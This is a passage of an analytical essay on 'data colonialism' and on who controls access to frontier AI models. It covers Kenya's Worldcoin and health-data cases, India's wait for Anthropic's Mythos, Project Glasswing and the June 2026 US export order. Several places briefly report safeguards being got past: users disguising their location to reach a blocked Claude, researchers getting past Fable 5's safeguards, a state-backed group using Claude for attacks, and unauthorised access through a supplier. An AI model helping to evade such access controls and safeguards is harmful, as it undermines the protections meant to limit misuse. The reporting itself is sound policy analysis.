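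The remaining difference is that taking land or cotton deprives the owner of it, while copying data leaves the owner with the original. In economists' terms, land and cotton are rival goods, meaning that one person's use of them prevents another's, and data is non-rival.

Copying data can still harm its owner. Once a foreign insurer has read a patient's file, the patient cannot make it secret again. A hospital with the only large set of records on a disease could charge researchers for access, but it would face competition if someone abroad sold a copy. Fingerprints and iris scans carry an additional risk because people cannot change them as they would a stolen password. These losses of privacy and bargaining power may be serious, but they differ from the loss of a harvest because the country can keep using its data and can start making better use of it at any time.

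Couldry and Mejias mostly avoid this objection, because in their view people lose autonomy. They also reject the popular comparison of data with oil, since oil exists whether or not anyone drills for it, while data about a person's life exists only after somebody has built a system to record it. That seems right, and it creates a difficulty for Harari's comparison of data with Egyptian cotton. In many cases the country had no store of data for foreigners to carry away, and instead lost the chance to build the recording system itself.

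### Critics of the word, and the replies

Some critics accept nearly all the facts and object only to the word "colonialism". *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* uses the term as shorthand for abuses by governments and companies that control internet technologies, but warns against applying the language of military domination to data extraction. The warning draws on the historian Frederick Cooper, who uses "leapfrogging" to mean jumping from a colonial past to the present and ignoring everything in between.

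The sociologist Antonio Casilli made a similar complaint in 2017. He argued that careless use of the word treats every unequal relation between countries as colonial and portrays former colonies as victims who never act for themselves. Segura and Waisbord, two scholars of Latin American media, considered "data extractivism" more accurate because the methods are not brutal. They added that Latin America's weaker infrastructure would keep data collection from spreading there as it had in Europe and North America. Couldry and Mejias answer that China built its own system of intense data collection in less than half a century, and that American companies are now supplying the connections that poorer countries lack. Events have favoured Couldry and Mejias on the spread of data collection, but their answer does not show that "extractivism" is the wrong word.

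A broad definition has another drawback. In Green European Journal's *Digital Colonialism* (2026), Renata Ávila Pinto, who heads the Open Knowledge Foundation and has used the term for nearly two decades, says the problem is one per cent of people against the other 99, and was never the Global South against the Global North. If she is right, almost everyone is colonised, and the term cannot explain how Kenya's position differs from that of other countries.

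Slobodian makes the most detailed criticism. He argues that real empires usually governed through local intermediaries, called compradors, rather than by overwhelming force from the centre, and that they traded as well as plundered, however unequal the terms. He adds that more than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions and funds, so the people whose data the companies harvest also profit from it. He suggests calling them "digital creoles", after settler populations who mixed with indigenous ones. In reply, Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still orders the world. They say they want to trace how colonialism led to capitalism's present form, and that they do not regard the present as "a cheap copy of the past".

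The point about shareholders weakens the claim that everyone is colonised, but not Harari's claim about countries, because Slobodian limits the point to the Global North. A teacher in Nairobi who uses Gmail is unlikely to have a pension that rises with Google's share price, so his argument gives a reason to think that the same extraction is less fair to her than to a teacher in Ohio.

### Four hard cases

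Data, labour and market share are different things to take, and people who speak of data colonies often run them together.

| Case | What the foreign side mainly obtains | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data labelling in Kenya | labour | individual workers, for wages |
| Worldcoin's iris scans in Kenya | data | individuals, for cryptocurrency |
| US health agreements in Africa | data | governments, for aid |
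| Free chatbot subscriptions in India | market share, and some data | individuals, for a free service |

**Data labelling.** Developers pay people to mark up examples that a model can learn from, for instance by drawing boxes around pedestrians in photographs or flagging passages that describe violence. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers had labelled passages about sexual abuse and killing for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, so the workers received between 11% and 16% of the price. Sama said the rest covered its other costs.

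These workers sold their labour, and the passages they read, which appeared to come from across the internet, gave OpenAI no information about Kenya. Their work therefore falls outside Harari's definition and the one in *The Costs of Connection*, which contrasts data colonialism with the older appropriation of labour. Kwet explicitly includes such work, as does Posada (2026) in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*. Posada interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and studied web traffic and the instructions workers receive. He argues that this model of AI production depends on existing social inequality and on power differences between countries.

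Sama ended its work for OpenAI in 2022. Kenya's courts have since shown some willingness to hold the foreign customer responsible as well as the local employer. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed Sama's former Facebook content moderators to pursue claims against Meta in Kenya.

Worldcoin, now called World, is an identity project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It scans people's irises to verify that each person is unique, and pays them in its own cryptocurrency. In Kenya, people received about $60 for a scan, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023), and the data protection regulator said the payment "borders on inducement". The government suspended the project in August 2023.

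The Katiba Institute, a campaign group, then sued. Only people whose data the company held could use the regulator's complaints procedure, but CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights cases, records that the court let the group sue in the public interest. allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data* reports that Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled in May 2025 that the company had not properly assessed the risks and that consent obtained with cryptocurrency was invalid. The company had also sent scans to servers in Germany and elsewhere without authorisation or adequate safeguards, the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported. Aburili ordered the company to delete the data. RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling* says that both the company and the regulator have confirmed the deletion.

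This is the clearest case of a foreign company taking data about poor people's bodies, and it fits Couldry and Mejias's definition well. It is also a case of a country successfully refusing. A Kenyan judge ordered the data deleted, and no foreign power prevented the order or punished Kenya for it. The case offers little evidence about where AI gets its abilities, because the scans were for checking identities.

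In September 2025 the US government announced a global health strategy that would replace much of its earlier aid with agreements between governments. Kenya signed the first of these that December, along with a separate agreement on sharing health data. The Kenyan government said it would share only aggregated data, without names. The deal was worth 208 billion shillings, or about $1.6 billion, according to Gitonga's *Court cancels Sh208b Kenya-US health deal over data privacy, Constitutional breaches*. A court suspended the data-sharing within days of the signing.

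On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared both agreements unconstitutional. *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework … Unconstitutional* (2026), by the Kenyan health-rights organisation KELIN, reports that the process leading to the signing breached Article 10 of the constitution, which lists public participation and transparency among the national values. If that was the decisive ground, a government could sign similar terms again after consulting the public properly. The government could also appeal.

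Zimbabwe had broken off talks on its own agreement in February 2026, giving up a proposed $367 million. Its government objected that the country would hand over samples and data with no guarantee of access to any resulting vaccines or treatments. This objection matches Harari's story of Egyptian cotton almost exactly. But the agreement concerned medicine, the American government's stated aim was to detect outbreaks, and aggregated counts of malaria cases would not help anyone blackmail a minister.

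The deal is troubling mainly because nobody asked patients for their consent, and the government that agreed for them needed money to treat people with HIV. Slobodian's point about intermediaries applies because the deal needed local officials' signatures. Governments could refuse, but Zimbabwe suffered for doing so, whereas nobody suffered when Kenya expelled Worldcoin.

In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity offered a free year of its paid service to the 360 million customers of Airtel, an Indian telecoms company. In October Google offered customers of Airtel's rival Jio 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan. In November OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year to anyone in India who signed up during a promotional period. Go normally cost 399 rupees a month, so the free year was worth 4,788 rupees.

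The companies mainly gain market share. People who have spent a year putting their work and questions into one chatbot may not want to switch to another, and an Indian developer will struggle to charge for something that OpenAI gives away. The companies also gain data, since OpenAI can train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations by default, including text in Indian languages that is scarce elsewhere. Kwet's definition fits this case best, though the users themselves lose nothing they had before.

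OpenAI's first free one-year subscriptions ended in November 2026, and the earliest free ones from Jio last until spring 2027. How many people then pay, and how many switch, will be better evidence of dependence than how many accepted the free offers. India rejected a similar offer in 2016, when its telecoms regulator banned the pricing behind Free Basics, Facebook's programme of free access to a limited set of websites. Couldry and Mejias cite the same programme in Africa as an example of the colonial legacy in technology.

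### How much AI depends on data from poorer countries

Most of the published evidence on language models weighs against the assumption, in Harari's first and third claims, that data from poorer countries helps to give AI its power. English accounts for over 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use as a source of training text. Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, accounts for about 0.2%, and Swahili for about 0.01%. Developers then filter the archive, which usually raises the English share. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that 93% of the words in its training data were English. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported 89.7% for English and 0.03% for Indonesian, and no African language reached the 0.005% needed to appear in its list.

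These figures classify text by language, which is a poor guide to country, because Indians, Nigerians and Kenyans write a great deal in English, and most of the world's Spanish and Portuguese comes from Latin America. The figures also describe old models. Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing such breakdowns, so outsiders don't know the proportions for 2026 models. Poorer countries probably contribute more than the language shares suggest, but the shares would have to be very far off for those countries to be the main source.

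A small share could still be essential, so it helps to ask what would happen without it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of fragments in the training data. E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments, and β came out at about 0.28. Suppose that a tenth of the data disappears. The last term, the part of the error due to limited data, then grows by a factor of

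(1/0.9)^0.28 ≈ 1.03,

or 3%. A later re-estimate of β by Epoch AI's researchers, at about 0.37, gives 4%. The total error grows by less than that, because the other two terms do not change.

The calculation assumes that the missing tenth resembles the rest. If a developer removed all the Swahili instead, the model's English would hardly change, but its Swahili would be close to useless. Data from Kenya therefore matters much more for serving Kenyans than for building a frontier model. So Kenya has less influence over the frontier developers than the phrase "data rich" implies, though it has some influence over anyone who wants to sell in Kenya.

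Developers also increasingly produce their own data. Some use one model to write training text for another. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024, on data that was about 40% synthetic. Developers can also give a model problems in mathematics or programming, let it try many solutions and reward the ones a computer confirms are correct. DeepSeek's R1 learned much of its reasoning this way. As a result, some of the most valuable abilities of recent models depend less on personal data than Harari assumed in 2018.

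Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it automatically, as with a mathematical proof. A computer can't confirm that a Hausa sentence sounds natural or that a patient got better. When successive models are trained on the output of earlier ones, they also lose unusual cases before common ones, as Shumailov and colleagues found in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Later work suggests that keeping the original human data in the training mix largely prevents this loss, but that helps English more than a language with little original data.

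### Speech and medical records

Speech is harder to replace than text, because many languages of the Global South are used mainly in conversation and on radio. Te Hiku Media had decades of Māori broadcasts, including the voices of elders who can no longer be recorded and who had learned the language before colonial policy distorted it. According to Hao, the station consulted its community throughout, used the archive to build a speech recognition tool for transcribing the recordings, and promised never to give the data to large technology companies.

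Ordinary modern speech is different because anyone with money and patience can record more of it. The BBC reported in 2025 that the African Next Voices project had collected 9,000 hours of speech in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant. That comes to about $244 an hour, and the grant would have bought about 65 Nvidia H100 chips at their release price. Such recordings are scarce today because few people have paid for them, so a country that withheld its own might only delay a determined foreign company.

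Medical records are probably the strongest case for Harari's premise. A record of what happened to patients over ten years takes ten years to make, and more compute can't shorten that. Diseases, treatments and genes also vary between populations, so a model trained on patients in Boston may do badly in Kampala. Data from one population is sometimes valuable to everyone. In 2006 American researchers reported that 2.6% of the Black participants in a long-running study had mutations that disable a gene called PCSK9. These people had 28% less LDL cholesterol than other Black participants and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease, and drug companies later developed medicines that imitate the effect.

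Such variants were much rarer among white participants, so researchers who had studied only Europeans might have missed the discovery. But the participants lived in the United States. A foreign developer may be able to replace an African country's genetic records with data from people of African descent elsewhere, or from a neighbouring country willing to share. It has far fewer alternative sources for records of local diseases, treatments and hospital outcomes.

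## Who decides which countries get the most powerful models

Few countries can build frontier models, and most of the others hold too little irreplaceable data to bargain with the companies that build them. Foreign companies and governments decide whether these countries can use the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from everyone except selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws in software. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, three days after their release.

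### From internal use to downloadable weights

Access to a model comes in degrees, and different people decide at each one.

| Degree of access | Who decides | Usual criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | the developer | whether release seems safe and worthwhile | a model still in testing |
| Named partners | the developer, often after talks with its government | importance of the partner's software, and its own security | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
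| Approved nationalities | the developer's government | risk that a hostile state would benefit | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Public remote access with excluded countries | the developer, within its government's sanctions | law, security, ownership of the customer | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Downloadable weights | the developer, once | mostly commercial strategy | DeepSeek's R1 |

A developer can widen or narrow access at any time until it publishes the weights.

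Two groups of users can use the same underlying model but get different abilities from it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against use in hacking, and a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. A country can therefore have access to one of the best models and still lack its most sensitive ability.

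Public remote access reaches almost every country. OpenAI allows developers to use its models only in the countries on a list it publishes. The list includes 185 of the 193 members of the United Nations, including every African member. The eight missing are Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in an excluded country such as China (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). A Nairobi company with a Chinese majority owner may not use Claude, even if Kenyan-owned companies can. Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

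The Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how little an excluded country may learn about the decision. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes people there opening Claude to a notice that it was unavailable in their region, and many getting in by disguising their location. In September 2026, after approaching Anthropic, the country's digital ministry announced that Claude was officially available. Neither side has said what the ministry asked for or what changed. American law alone is unlikely to explain the exclusion, because OpenAI's list of supported countries includes the DRC.

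### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack.

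Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing widely used software. It named eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. It chose the partners itself, but was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

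Companies and governments elsewhere soon asked to join. Ten days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that three Indian payment companies, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, had asked for access. Nasscom also wrote to Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. On 23 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of the country's banks and called the threat "unprecedented".

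Rich countries also lacked access. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology". Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he accepted the need to prevent misuse but worried that exclusive access would distort competition. A bank that can test its systems with the best available tool has an advantage over one that cannot, even if nobody attacks either.

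On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the partners' software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

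Anthropic did not publish the names of the countries included in its expansion of Mythos access. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names 14 of them, citing a person familiar with the matter: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only emerging economy among them, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete, so the unnamed countries may include some from either region.

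The 100-million figure helps explain the pattern. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack that disrupted every Kenyan's life would fall well short of it. Belgium is much smaller, but it has Swift and Euroclear, which handle payment messages and securities for much of the world, and both joined in June. Choosing partners by how many people depend on their software is a reasonable way to protect the most people when places are few, but it favours countries that supply software and services to the rest of the world over those that mainly use them. Brazil, whose instant payment system serves well over 100 million people, seems to have met the test.

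### India's seven-month wait

India was on the June list, but accounts differ on whether Indian organisations had received access. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that a small number of public and private organisations had, without naming any. Business Today (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services would be among them, along with CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team. But on 3 July S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that India was still talking to the Americans about joining Glasswing. Ten days later he said that access involved a formal process still under negotiation, and that US export restrictions were a hurdle.

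The reports are hard to reconcile. Some Indian companies may have joined the programme while the government waited, or the Indian bodies may have been accepted in principle and then held up by security checks or the US order of 12 June. In either case, a place in the programme did not give the national cybersecurity agency access to the model.

CERT-In meanwhile set up a "war room" to test software with other models, but it is unclear how well these could replace Mythos. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports Krishnan as saying that existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), by the news agency IANS, gives the same figure as the share of Mythos's capability that the substitutes offered. Neither report mentions a measurement behind it. The remaining 30 to 40% could also matter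 more than its size suggests, because defenders without the strongest model will leave open the flaws that only it can find.

CERT-In received access to Claude Mythos in early November, nearly seven months after the model's launch, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Even then, officials planned to send material through the model slowly, so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Testing a country's critical software on a foreign company's computers may reveal the software's weaknesses to that company.

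Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that have applied since October, all of which include recent Mythos models. An independent researcher with a paid account and a government identity document can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The second tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences. The highest, Specialized Access, covers high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

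For most defenders, this is much better than an invitation-only list. A bank in Ghana can now apply without being important to 100 million people. But an organisation that wants to run the most dangerous tests on its own country's power grid needs approval from a foreign company, which consults a foreign government on the decision.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department prohibiting any foreign national from accessing the models without a licence. The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans abroad were still entitled to use the models.

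Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It supported a power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. In later tests, the company found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards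 were extraordinarily strong.

The restrictions ended in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, would get the model. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when the foreign members of Glasswing could have Mythos 5.

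Politics may have influenced the decision. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own product as dangerous. If the first group is right, hundreds of millions of users lost a service because of an American political dispute in which their countries had no part.

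The shutdown alarmed India even though the order had not singled it out. On 25 June, at a summit in Washington, Krishnan said that a technology could not become part of public services if "abrupt cutoffs" were possible. According to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), by the news agency ANI, American officials told him that access would not be a problem for trusted partners. The report mentions no written commitment and no definition of "trusted". *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shutdown led to calls in India for the country to build its own AI, including a proposal for a fund of $5 billion a year.

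### Why treating remote access as an export was new

Governments developed export controls for things that cross a border, such as machines, blueprints or computer files. The controls also cover "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States passes controlled technology to a foreigner there. Remote access to an AI model fits neither case easily, because the model's weights never leave the owner's computers.

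In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. The cloud industry relied on those opinions. In the June letter, the department nevertheless treated access to a model as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Mayer Brown, identifies this as one of several departures from past practice. The department also treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered only weights or source code.

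The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown calls its use against all foreigners unprecedented.

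A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. By then the government had shown that a letter to one company could interrupt access everywhere within hours, long before a court could rule.

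If remote access counts as an export, any American AI company, not just Anthropic, may need a licence to serve a foreign customer whenever the department says so. Another law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to apply a future order to foreigners alone. In June Americans lost the models too, which gave the government a reason to end the restrictions quickly. That reason would be weaker if only foreigners were affected.

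### Country tiers and informal requests

An earlier American government had tried to sort countries openly. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Australia, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely.
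- Most other countries could import a limited number, about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, although small orders did not count and approved cloud companies could bring in more. India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia were all in this tier, as were Switzerland, Israel and Poland.
- China, Russia and some twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could import almost none.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies from the allied countries. It did not restrict open-weight models. People in middle-tier countries could still have used American models remotely, so a Kenyan bank could have continued to send its requests to a data centre in Virginia. The rule would mainly have limited emerging economies' ability to train and host large models.

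On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials complained that the rule was bureaucratic and demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. The June 2026 letter was in one respect harsher, because it treated British and Indian users no better than Chinese ones. It was also harder to plan for, since any government could look up its position in the unequal tiers, but nobody outside Washington could have predicted the letter.

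The government can also limit access without giving an order. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that only a small group of vetted partners received the model at first, and that OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. The company called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks.

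OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but its main competitor had lost two products to an export order two weeks earlier, so the request was probably less voluntary than it appeared. A foreign government that objects to such an arrangement has no official decision to appeal, because formally the company made the choice itself.

### Models that stay inside the company

The narrowest degree of access, internal use only, became a public issue late in 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI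 replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Countries without their own developers could not even negotiate for a model that a company used internally without disclosing its existence. India could ask for Mythos because Anthropic had announced it. Publicly available models would also become a poor guide to the state of the art, so a ministry could overestimate how close its own systems were to the frontier.

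The developer's home government would be in a better position. In June, Anthropic promised designated American agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies could test them before release. If Anthropic then kept such a model internal, the US government might be the only one to have examined it. Early access would be justified on safety grounds, since somebody outside the company should check a dangerous model. An agency from another country could do part of that work, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos Preview in April.

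### The case for restricted release

Early access to a powerful model gives the companies that maintain important software time to repair security flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Even if a model finds flaws in minutes, defenders need time to confirm that each one is real, write a correction, test it and get users to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so if everyone receives the model on the same day, attacks can begin before most of the repairs are done.

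By June, Glasswing's partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is good evidence that the model helps defenders find flaws, but Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and correcting them. The value of the head start therefore depends on how fast people can do that work.

Limiting who can use powerful models reduces the number of people who could misuse them, and such misuse already happens. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government bodies, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90% of the operations. That case supports caution about general release, but it also shows that excluding a country may not stop attackers, because the group used Claude even though Anthropic did not offer it in China. A spy agency can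 get around such a restriction by hiding its location, but a Congolese ministry can hardly run a public service through accounts it is not supposed to have.

Limiting access to a small group of partners does not guarantee security either. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside supplier's systems on the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it had found no effect on its own systems. Each new partner creates another place where this can happen, which is a serious reason to admit partners slowly.

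### The same attacks without the same defences

The main objection is that attackers can also target organisations outside the programme. A criminal group with a comparable model can attack a bank in Lagos as easily as one in New York, but only the New York bank may have had the chance to test its systems first. Kazim Rizvi, the founder of the Indian policy group The Dialogue, told ThePrint that India's exclusion was "a security and sovereignty concern".

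Defenders of Glasswing are right that, for software everyone shares, giving the model to the maker protects more people than giving it to each user would. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, the fix is free to servers in Nairobi and New York alike. An industry expert who spoke anonymously to ThePrint made a similar point, saying that the systems at risk are ordinary operating systems and banking software, which their makers need to test and correct continually.

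The reply does not cover software a country builds for itself. India's identity system, Aadhaar, and its Unified Payments Interface, which handles more than 18 billion transactions a month, are unlike anything Apple or JPMorganChase maintains. Rizvi feared that a model of this kind could combine several modest flaws across connected systems into a serious attack. An American partner has no reason to look for those flaws and usually lacks permission to do so. Kenya's mobile payment systems and Brazil's Pix present the same problem.

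Even for shared software, the benefit is uneven. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who has not yet installed it is in more danger than before. ThePrint cites an estimate by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. In April, CERT-In told Indian organisations to install critical fixes within 24 hours, but ThePrint says the country's public banks and government departments do not meet that deadline. A hospital with one overworked technician could be worse off for a while because partners in richer countries find flaws so well. Early access to Mythos would not help that hospital much, because it needs more staff and automatic updates.

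The objection therefore supports a narrower demand than equal access for everyone. National response teams and the operators of a country's self-built systems have the strongest claim to early access, because nobody else will do their testing. Anthropic's verification programme now accepts applications from these bodies. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company also created a fund to give developers of open-source software $35 million of free use. The numbers of African and Latin American organisations that have applied and been accepted are not public.

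### When rivals offer similar models

Restrictions on one developer accomplish less if others sell similar models. Anthropic predicted in June that many AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had similar abilities, and that a larger group of trusted partners could use it.

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the June order did little for American security because it left GPT-5.5 untouched, while giving OpenAI an advantage and taking a useful tool away from defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute found that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step network attack, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, less often than Mythos Preview. That difference might matter to an attacker who can try only once,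 but an attacker who can keep trying would lose much less by using the weaker model.

Cody also compares the order with American attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s, which failed because the mathematics was public. He adds that controls on chip-making machines work better because the machines are heavy and few companies make them, whereas a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. But Fable 5's users had only remote access, which Anthropic ended worldwide in one evening. The encryption precedent applies to models whose weights are public or stolen, but it is weak evidence of how much power a government has over remote access.

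Competition between developers also shortens the time an excluded country must go without a capable model. India's war room could start work in the summer because other models were good enough for much of the testing. But most of those models come from companies in the same two countries. If Washington had sent OpenAI and Google the same letter on 12 June, India would have had to rely on Chinese models, open-weight models or its own.

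## What unequal access does to emerging economies

India's wait for Mythos was a problem for its cybersecurity agency, but Indian students and shopkeepers would hardly have noticed it, because they could still buy ordinary models. For most people in emerging economies, AI's effect on their incomes depends on how much it takes over work that their countries sell abroad and how much it supplies expertise that their countries lack.

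### Cheap labour and cheap expertise

The case for pessimism starts with wages. A British bank sends its customers' calls to Manila because an agent there costs so much less than one in Leeds that the saving outweighs the trouble of supervising staff overseas. If software can answer the calls for even less, the wage difference no longer matters. The bank buys the software, probably from an American company, and the Philippines loses the export. The call centre can try to keep the bank's business by using AI itself, but then part of its fee goes abroad to pay for the model.

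Programming is exposed in the same way, and Anthropic notes that India exports more IT services than any other country. Garments, Harari's main example, are a weaker case so far, because language models cannot sew and robots have long struggled with limp cloth. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in the 2010s, but announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia. Better AI may lead to better sewing robots, but Dhaka's garment workers seem less exposed for now than Manila's call-centre agents.

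The case for optimism is that AI could help most where expertise is scarce. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. A second opinion from a model would help them more than it would help a doctor in Boston with specialists nearby. The same reasoning applies to schools. According to World Bank figures, about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a text suited to their age.

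### Adding up gains and losses

The net effect on a country's income in one year is

N = G − P − L

where G is the extra output from using AI, P is what the country pays foreign suppliers for it, and L is the export earnings it loses when foreign customers replace its workers with AI.

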